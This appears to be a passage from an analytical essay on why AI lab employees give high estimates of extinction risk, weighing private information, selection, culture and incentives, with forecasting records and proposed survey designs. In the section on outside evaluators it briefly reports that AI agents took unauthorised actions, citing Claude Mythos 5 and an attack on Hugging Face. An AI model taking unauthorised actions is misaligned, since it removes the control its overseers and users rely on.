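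Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests a subtler source of shared error. Her "weak guess" is that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as if it were unlimited. If companies have some incentive to build AI systems that act on their own, people assume that extremely independent systems will appear at once. If a regulation would not stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless. She adds that this diagnosis may be very unfair. If she is right, people who learned to reason from one another will make the same mistake separately, without any pressure to conform, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

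None of this shows that the shared view is wrong. People who know one another may agree because they learned the same sound arguments, as engineers do about the need for expansion joints in bridges. Most members of the OpenAI group that recognised early how far AI could improve with scale knew one another well. An outsider could easily have put their confidence down to groupthink, but they turned out to be right.

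Outsiders can often judge an argument without relying on how many people accept it. The best-known arguments for high estimates are in books and papers, so lab employees' agreement adds little for a reader who has studied them carefully. But some of the reasoning is not written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, was prompted partly by the fact that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and coworking spaces. A good argument that circulates only in conversation is also a kind of private information, and the labs could share it without revealing anything about their models.

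## Do incentives push the stated numbers up or down?

Incentives can make the estimate a lab employee gives a journalist differ from the one she holds, whereas selection and lab culture affect the belief itself. Critics of the labs think incentives inflate the public numbers. Jacob Coxon thinks incentives lower them, saying that executives soften their wording for the press and admit more fear in private.

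### Fear as advertising

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, lists motives for exaggerating AI's dangers. He writes that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, because anything that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". He adds that alarming talk is an easy way to get attention and lets a company present itself as careful and its competitors as reckless. Ng accuses nobody by name and concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

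Other critics made the same case after Coxon resigned. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton told NPR that the story of existential risk benefits companies "looking for immense investment" (*Could AI kill us all?*, 2026). Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a campaign against AI, calls such warnings "criti-hype", or self-promotion that looks like self-criticism. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached their stock market listings (International Business Times).

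Serazio adds that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, even if nobody intends it to. This makes the argument easier to accept, but it also means that the advertising effect is no reason to doubt the numbers. A mountain guide who warns that a route kills people makes the climb sound more impressive, and he may still believe the warning. To show that Dario Amodei's 25 percent is inflated, a critic would need some sign that he privately believes a lower figure.

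If talk of extinction sold AI, more of the industry would presumably use it. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, but its CEO, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven the same year. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had earlier called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only head of one of the largest technology companies who said outright that AI could end humanity.

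But those companies sell many ordinary products, while a frontier lab has to persuade investors to pay for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The marketing argument is more plausible for a frontier lab than for Amazon.

Investors' reactions don't settle which way the incentives push. After her remark about marketing, Hall urged investors not to buy shares in a company with such values, so the message did not work on her. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had every reason to question whether a company whose models misbehave could keep growing. But Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* reports that investors "piled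 in anyway" when Anthropic listed. The investor Paul Kedrosky told the programme that people saw a last chance to make money before something worse happened. The warnings evidently didn't scare off enough buyers to matter. They may not have attracted any either, since buyers could have been drawn by Anthropic's revenue, which had grown twelvefold in 2025.

### Rules that burden rivals

Companies can also use fear to get regulation that suits them, which economists call regulatory capture. Ng says companies training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open models, which anyone can download. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy"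 that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal, and Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman's investment firm owns part of Anthropic, so his defence, like the statements he was defending, came from someone with a financial interest in the company.

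Two California bills fit poorly with the accusation that AI labs spread fear to get rules that would burden their rivals. Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025, but that law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic but not startups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's opposition would be odd if it had been spreading fear to get such rules. A weaker version of the accusation may still hold, because a very large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than one that has just crossed the threshold.

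Raising an alarm can also hurt the company that raises it. Sacks's attack is one example, and in 2026 the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain because the company demanded extra safeguards on military uses of its models. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). That dispute was about military use, not extinction, but it suggests that officials do not reliably reward a company for worrying about its own products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a "doom loop" driven by fear of change rather than accusing Coxon of marketing.

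### Reasons to sound calm

Lab leaders have tended to sound calmer on formal occasions. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about his 2015 warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, but then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement about extinction. Amodei gave his range of 10 to 25 percent on a podcast that year but gave senators no number when he testified.

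Both men then wrote more optimistically about AI. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction, and the only specific downside it names is disruption to the labour market. The following month, Amodei published a long essay about the benefits of AI, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Both companies were raising a great deal of money at the time, so this shift would be surprising if alarm were a reliable way to raise it.

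Amodei later became blunter again. He told Big Technology in *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. Some critics think he wants to slow AI down and shut out competitors. Either his stated reason or the motive his critics suspect would explain why he spoke more often and more forcefully in 2025.

Anthropic's stock market filing, an S-1, shows how the company describes the danger when it can be sued for misleading people. Risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's list took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the length of the list is a poor measure of how worried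 a company is. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks, and a company that leaves one out gives its shareholders grounds to sue.

The wording is more informative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process Evan Hubinger says he fears. thezvi is very worried about AI himself and probably wanted more alarm than securities lawyers would allow. Still, a few weeks after Hubinger told the public that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, the company described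 the same danger to investors in much milder terms, as we would expect if Coxon is right about softened phrasing.

### What staff may say

Until 2024 many people who left OpenAI could not safely criticise it. In May of that year Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, dropped the term, and released most former staff from their promises.

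Before that, the silence of former OpenAI employees was no evidence that they were unworried. But the agreement restricted criticism of OpenAI more than forecasts about AI. Someone who had signed it could say that AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, as long as they did not blame a particular OpenAI test or decision. Ordinary confidentiality agreements, which bind staff at all the labs, similarly let people give a number but not the evidence for it.

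The lack of proof that Coxon's critics complained about is a weak argument for either side. Insiders who had alarming evidence and obeyed their contracts would offer a strong opinion with few details, as he did, and so would insiders who had no such evidence.

Current staff have more to fear than a lawsuit. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some lab employees. Large developers may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The developers must also let these employees make anonymous internal reports.

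This law doesn't make it safer to post an estimate on X. It covers reports to authorities and managers about specific dangers, and a general belief that superintelligence is 25 percent likely to end badly hardly counts as one. It protects safety staff but not pretraining researchers, and Coxon was a pretraining researcher until his last week at Anthropic. If the law works well, officials will learn more of what insiders know, but the public will hear about as much as before.

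### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a friend who tells you which café he is going to has no reason to lie if he wants to meet you there. But listeners should discount cheap talk when the speaker would gain from being believed even if the message were false.

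A costly signal is more convincing because it is harder for an insincere person to send. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people. If a degree took everyone the same effort, the less able would be just as willing to get one, and employers would learn nothing from it.

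Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab employee means what she says about extinction. If sincere people are twice as likely as insincere ones to post a frightening estimate, her post raises that chance to 67 percent. If they are twenty times as likely to risk most of their savings over it, seeing her do so raises the chance from 50 to 95 percent.

Daniel Kokotajlo comes closest to that case. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, believing that he would lose vested equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the term and he kept the equity, but he couldn't have known this when he refused. His belief in a 70 percent chance of doom probably made refusing easier, since savings are worth less to someone who doubts he will live to spend them. Refusing would have been much harder for an employee who was only pretending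 to be afraid.

Coxon gave up less, but still a lot of money, since Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left the company after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, and that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has equity in OpenAI and might profit if fear raised the value of the whole industry. But he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so he was probably not trying to promote its shares.

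Fame can partly make up for the shares someone gives up by resigning, especially fame among people who already share their concerns. Coxon's post got more than 150 million views, according to Claims Journal. Researchers who resigned over safety after years in the job presumably kept their vested stock, as Mills notes, but they still gave up future pay, and most of them, unlike Coxon, received little attention.

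| Act | What the person stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's exit agreement, 2024 | Vested equity, about 85% of his family's net worth | He kept the equity after OpenAI dropped the term |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic before his equity vests, 2026 | All of his Anthropic equity | He lost it, but kept his OpenAI equity |
| Hubinger publishes his estimate while employed, 2026 | His employer's goodwill, possibly his job | Anthropic declined to comment |
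| Anthropic and OpenAI staff sign the July 2026 letter | Very little, since both companies endorsed it | No reported penalty |

Hubinger's post is hard to classify because it was risky only if Anthropic did not welcome it. Axios reported that people took it for either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing. A gaffe seems more likely, because US securities rules limit how a company may promote itself before a share sale, and a stunt by a senior employee would have risked breaking them.

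Company leaders have rarely backed their statements about extinction with commercial sacrifices. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down requires little of Anthropic unless others agree, and thezvi interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that it will not slow down alone. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is a stronger commitment, because it made that promise without waiting for its competitors. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman has signalled that OpenAI will not go public while safety problems mount. Waiting could be expensive, although companies also postpone listings for ordinary commercial reasons.

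The leaders' decision to keep building AI is only weak evidence that they don't believe their own numbers, though many people treat it as conclusive. Someone who gives a 25 percent chance of disaster can consistently carry on if he thinks a careless rival will build the same system anyway. Someone who was exaggerating the risk would also carry on.

Even a large financial sacrifice shows only that a person believes something strongly. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end that May, and nobody doubted his sincerity. Kokotajlo's refusal makes it very likely that he meant his 70 percent, but it does not make the estimate more accurate.

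Giving up shares also doesn't show that Coxon had private evidence. A researcher who fears extinction because of a secret test result and one who fears it equally because of a Nick Bostrom book would be equally willing to give up their shares. The sacrifice is therefore no evidence of where the fear came from (its likelihood ratio is 1). Coxon did not claim otherwise, and he said he revealed no company secrets.

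### Talking oneself into it

Incentives can also change what people sincerely believe. Ng says he has seen people make mild remarks about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. He adds that people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. Someone whose beliefs changed this way will make real sacrifices for them, so those sacrifices can't show whether incentives helped shape the beliefs.

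Lab staff have other reasons to overestimate the danger. Working on the most consequential technology in history is more exciting than working on office software, and a safety team's budget and influence depend on there being a danger to guard against. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, concludes that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and says most of their predictions have been wrong. That is too sweeping, since Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI were right about what scale would do. But they were forecasting capabilities, and nobody has a track record of forecasting catastrophe.

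There are equally strong reasons to underestimate the risk. Anyone who thinks their work might kill their children will find it hard to enjoy a large salary, and the easiest solution is to decide that the risk is small. Staff can also justify their jobs without lowering their estimates. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, motivated reasoning at Anthropic may distort staff's views of their rivals more than their views of the risk.

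Academics are not neutral either. Dekeyser wants more attention for the effects of data centres on water supplies and electricity bills, and so has a reason to resent talk of extinction. Ng calls himself "strongly pro open source", and heavy safety rules could make open models difficult to release. A machine learning professor who accepted a 25 percent risk would have to ask whether she should still be training students for the labs. But safety grants and press coverage reward professors who are worried. The broad researcher surveys avoid some of these pressures because respondents have no employer or audience to please when they answer, but the surveys can't remove biases that respondents already have.

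### Leaders and ordinary staff

Leaders have a much stronger financial motive to exaggerate than other staff. Suppose frightening publicity raised the value of a $2 trillion company by 0.1 percent. A founder with a 1 percent stake would gain $20 million, while an engineer with $5 million in shares would risk her career to gain $5,000, about a day's pay. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a chief executive of marketing, but marketing is a poor explanation for an estimate from someone like Hubinger or Neel Nanda unless the company encouraged them to exaggerate, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

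Incentives seem to explain Altman's statements better than Amodei's. Altman warned of extinction in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, which presented itself as a safer home for AI. He was reassuring by the time it had a successful product to protect, though he may simply have changed his mind. Amodei's stated range has barely moved since 2023, while Anthropic grew from a small company into one worth around a trillion dollars, so his estimate does not seem to follow the company's commercial needs. He does vary how often he mentions it and to whom. He has been blunter with interviewers than he was with senators or Anthropic was with investors, so incentives have more likely softened the leaders' public statements overall than made them more alarming.

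For most employees the safest choice is to say nothing. Axios reported that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly "spooked" in private conversations over several months, which supports Coxon's claim that the public record understates their fear. But calm employees can have reason to stay silent too. An Anthropic engineer who puts the risk at one in a thousand has little to gain from publicly contradicting her chief executive, whose estimate is 250 times hers.

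## How could the explanations be told apart?

Interviews and posts are a poor way to separate the explanations, because an employee who has seen an alarming test result would tell a journalist much the same thing as one who has read an alarming book. Forecasts that can be proven wrong are more useful. If lab staff have private information about where AI is heading, they should predict its progress better than outsiders do, and anyone can check their record without seeing that information.

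### Insiders' forecasting record

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. A little over seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the 90 percent prediction against Anthropic's own code, the interpretation most favourable to him. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded that this applied to many teams but not uniformly.

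Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's forecast after a year and guessed that AI might well be generating 90 percent of all new lines of code. According to Anthropic's research on recursive self-improvement, Claude's share of the company's merged code was over 80 percent in May 2026. Amodei was right about the direction but too early, probably by eight months or more.

The Redwood researcher had expected the forecast to fail, and claims to have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning the researcher gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. So an outsider, though one who talks to Anthropic staff, predicted Anthropic's progress better than its chief executive. The same researcher puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20 percent. Takeover is a broader event than extinction, but this is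 still a very high estimate from someone who works outside the labs and thinks Amodei exaggerates how fast they are progressing.

OpenAI set target dates for an automated research intern and an automated AI researcher. These goals are harder to score because the company chose and defined them, and decided for itself that it had reached the first. A company can also hit a target by spending more on it, so success may reflect control over its own plans more than foresight.

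Former insiders have left more detailed records. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published about a year after he left OpenAI, describes how AI could automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), his team estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the speed-up of AI research was behind it. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 66 percent of the predicted pace when measured against the graph the team first shared, which contained an error, and at 104 percent when measured against a corrected version.

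The team graded its own work, but not leniently, and its timelines lengthened over 2025. It had also imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now thinks the real lead is two months at most. The team was wrong about how far ahead a lab can get, which a former OpenAI employee should have been well placed to judge.

Kokotajlo wrote his most admired forecast, the blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year before OpenAI hired him, so it did not depend on inside access. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares the post to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. He was already good at forecasting AI when he got the job, as the selection explanation would suggest.

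Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of his major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Outsiders on the same kind of question

Most experts without access have made the opposite mistake, expecting slower progress than occurred. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of more than 300 AI experts, most of whom work outside the frontier labs, to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's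 GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved just five, but the median expert had expected this to take about five years.

Similarly, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. That spring, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

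People who follow AI closely but don't work at a lab have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the predictions of 421 people the AI Digest recruited, mainly through its newsletter and X. They were mostly junior, and three quarters of them thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two others. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

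| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Share of code that AI writes, taken as Anthropic's merged code | 90% in 3 to 6 months | About 50% after 7 months |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified (software problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI Digest respondents, median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
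| AI Digest respondents, median | FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents, median | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents, median | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Expert panel, median | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |

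Lab staff with access to the accounts could have forecast revenue better than the AI Digest respondents, but revenue has little bearing on extinction. On capabilities, the insiders and former insiders in the table were too optimistic and the expert panel too pessimistic, while the well-informed amateurs came closest. The comparison is rough because these people did not all answer the same questions, but it provides no evidence that predicting AI progress a year ahead requires a lab job.

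The expert panel allows a fairer comparison because 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy experts. The lab staff are too few to reveal a modest difference, and they are grouped with other industry members. But if lab staff knew that progress was about to become much faster than outsiders thought, their forecasts should have raised the industry group's.

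Some lab staff certainly know things that outsiders would pay for. OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or the trades. The data firm Unusual Whales has flagged 77 bets on OpenAI-related events as suspicious, but it based this on patterns such as the age of the accounts, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Prosecutors have also charged a Google engineer with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million from bets on search trends, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*.

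These cases concern company news, where nobody doubts that employees have an advantage. A market can't test employees' views on extinction in the same way, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

### Does short-term skill carry over to extinction?

Even if lab staff proved to be better forecasters of AI progress, outsiders would still need a reason to think that this skill extends to a catastrophe that has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a link in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both near-term events and risks to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

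Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI won gold in July 2025. Across four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. This is some support for trusting the experts, who were the more worried group. But across all the questions, including those on climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk was close to zero.

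The result gives little support to either side. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so predicting no change did about as well as individual forecasters. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. Until then, the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

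Conditional forecasts are another way to judge how much inside knowledge of the speed of AI progress could matter. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two possible worlds.

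| Catastrophe before the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid world, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. An insider who knew for certain that this world was coming, but otherwise thought like the median expert on the panel, would put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction, a much narrower event, at more than 10 percent by 2036. To reach his estimate, the insider would also have to consider fast progress more dangerous than the panel does.

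### Outsiders who see inside

Letting outside evaluators see the labs' private evidence is a more direct test than scoring forecasts. If the evidence is alarming, evaluators who start with ordinary estimates should raise them after seeing it. Their estimates should stay about the same if the staff's high estimates come from selection.

METR and the UK AI Security Institute have had this kind of access. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was fairly reassuring about the agents' motives, but the UK institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. These findings concern particular systems, and neither organisation appears to have published estimates of catastrophe risk made before and after its staff saw the material.

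Paul Christiano sounded more alarmed after working on AI safety for the US government, but he had given a high estimate before he took the job. Buck Shlegeris's contacts at the labs disagree about how much inside information changed their views. He thinks he currently learns enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions, partly because anyone can study open models, which are not far behind the labs' own and show how developers train such systems.

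Sarma and colleagues, in a report for the research organisation RAND, state that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data "often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk". If that is right, access to the same data will not by itself produce agreement. But the statement is a general judgement, not a measurement, and language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which its human authors then revised and checked.

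The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit in September 2026 could see far more than earlier outsiders. The arrangement is too new for the public to have learned much from it. It would also be a poor way to separate the effect of private information from that of lab culture, because an evaluator who spends a year inside Anthropic both reads the training logs and hears colleagues talk about "crunch time". If her estimate rises, nobody will know whether the logs or the conversations raised it.

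Three changes would make it a better test. Each evaluator could record an estimate before entering the lab and another afterwards. A second group could study the same documents outside the lab, so that any difference between the groups would measure the effect of spending time with lab staff. Some evaluators should be sceptics, because people who choose to assess dangerous AI for a living probably worry about it already.

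The evaluators could then publish how much the material moved them without revealing what it was. Suppose a sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and a worried evaluator's from 20 to 50 percent. Their estimates are still far apart, but both have multiplied their odds by about four, so they agree about the strength of the evidence. An outsider who trusts them and starts at 5 percent could move to about 17 percent. Competitors would learn nothing they could copy.

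### What argument alone can do

The institute's 2022 tournament also tested whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

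The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller exercise, run in 2023 and reported in 2024, concentrated on AI. The worried group's median estimate, expressed as odds, was about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times after eight weeks. On a logarithmic scale, which suits odds because evidence multiplies them, the gap shrank by about 8 percent.

A Vox article excerpted by Ethical Psychology concludes that differences in access to information can't explain the disagreement, since the participants would otherwise have changed their views much more. That is a fair conclusion about public information, but neither exercise could test private information, because participants could argue only from material they were free to share. The gap between Amodei and the typical researcher is also only about 6 to 1 in odds, much smaller than the 208 to 1 gap that remained after eight weeks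 of argument. If priors can explain the larger gap, they could easily explain the smaller one.

A version with lab staff could measure the parts separately. Insiders and outsiders would first argue from public evidence alone. The insiders would then show their confidential evidence to the outsiders, who would be legally bound to secrecy. Everyone would give an estimate after each stage. For example, the insiders might start at 25 percent and stay there, while the outsiders might go from 5 to 8 percent after the public stage and to 10 percent after the confidential one.

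| Stage | Outsiders' estimate | Odds multiplied by | Share of the original gap (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | | |
| After public arguments | 8% | 1.65 | 27% |
| After confidential evidence | 10% | 1.28 | 13% |
| Still unexplained | 25% needed | 3 | 60% |

In this invented case, the insiders' better grasp of public evidence would explain about a quarter of the gap and private information about an eighth. The rest would probably come from priors, or from pressures on one side that no argument removes. If private information were the main cause, the outsiders' estimates would change mostly after the confidential stage. The public arguments come first because outsiders who saw the confidential documents before them might credit the documents with changes that the arguments would have produced anyway.

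### Following people into the labs and out again

None of these tests shows how working at a lab changes people's views. Researchers could measure this by anonymously surveying the same people before they join, every year while they work there, and for several years after they leave. The institute's expert panel shows that people will answer such surveys repeatedly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in two surveys nine months apart, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-level scale. If most people's views are this stable, a large change after joining a lab should stand out.

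The sample would begin with everyone who reaches the final stage of hiring for technical jobs at the participating labs, including people who decline an offer and people the lab rejects. Those two groups are useful because they wanted or considered a lab job but never saw the lab's private information. For each person hired, the researchers would also recruit an academic with the same field, seniority and publication record. They should not match people on their opinions about AI risk, because that would hide any difference that existed before anyone was hired.

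A modest panel could be enough. If individual changes in opinion, measured in log odds, have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is only a guess, about 75 new hires and 75 academics would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that lab work doubles the odds people give to catastrophe, on average. If lab work typically raised estimates from 5 to 25 percent, about a dozen people in each group would be enough. A larger panel would still be useful for comparing teams and replacing people who stop answering.

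Recruiting lab staff would be the hard part. In the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the researchers' lists (3.5 percent) completed a survey, compared with 8.5 percent of the computer scientists. At the industry rate, finding 75 new hires would take more than 2,000 invitations. The researchers adjusted for low response by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this works only for traits they can observe, such as career stage. It would not help if worried employees were more willing to answer than calm ones. A lab could raise the response rate by encouraging its staff to take part, though some would then doubt that their answers were anonymous.

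The questions should stay identical from year to year, since small differences in wording can change the answers as much as a new job does. One question could ask for the probability, within ten years and by 2100, of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the phrase used in the AI Impacts surveys. A second could ask when AI will outperform people at every task, and a third how likely catastrophe is if it does. Someone whose ten-year estimate rose only because she expects such AI sooner would not change her answer to the third question.

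The panel should ask for probabilities directly. *A major flaw* (2025) criticises the institute for asking its experts what share of their fellow panellists would choose a certain scenario in 2030 and then reporting the answers as the scenario's probability. Someone sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose it would answer 30, and so would someone with little confidence in that guess.

A lab panel could tie part of participants' pay to their accuracy on questions that resolve, as Murphy and colleagues do. This would show whether insiders gain any forecasting skill from their access. Each participant could also say privately what estimate they would give a journalist. The difference between that number and their own estimate would directly measure the effect of incentives.

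| Explanation | When applying | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | About the same as academics | Rises when they see restricted results | Stays high, and academics catch up as the evidence becomes public |
| Better reading of public evidence | Higher among people who have already trained large models | Rises with experience, whatever their access | Stays high |
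| Selection | Already high, even among finalists who never join | Changes about as much as academics' estimates | Changes about as much as academics' estimates |
| Lab culture | About the same as academics | Moves towards colleagues' estimates, whatever their access | Drifts back |
| Incentives | Private estimate about the same as academics | Private estimate stable, but the number for journalists differs from it | The number for journalists moves towards the private one |

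The last column is the least reliable. Many people who leave a lab keep the same friends, move to a competitor or join a safety organisation, so lab culture may influence them long after they leave. People who leave because they are worried also differ from the colleagues who stay. The researchers should therefore compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, and keep surveying people who move to jobs outside AI.

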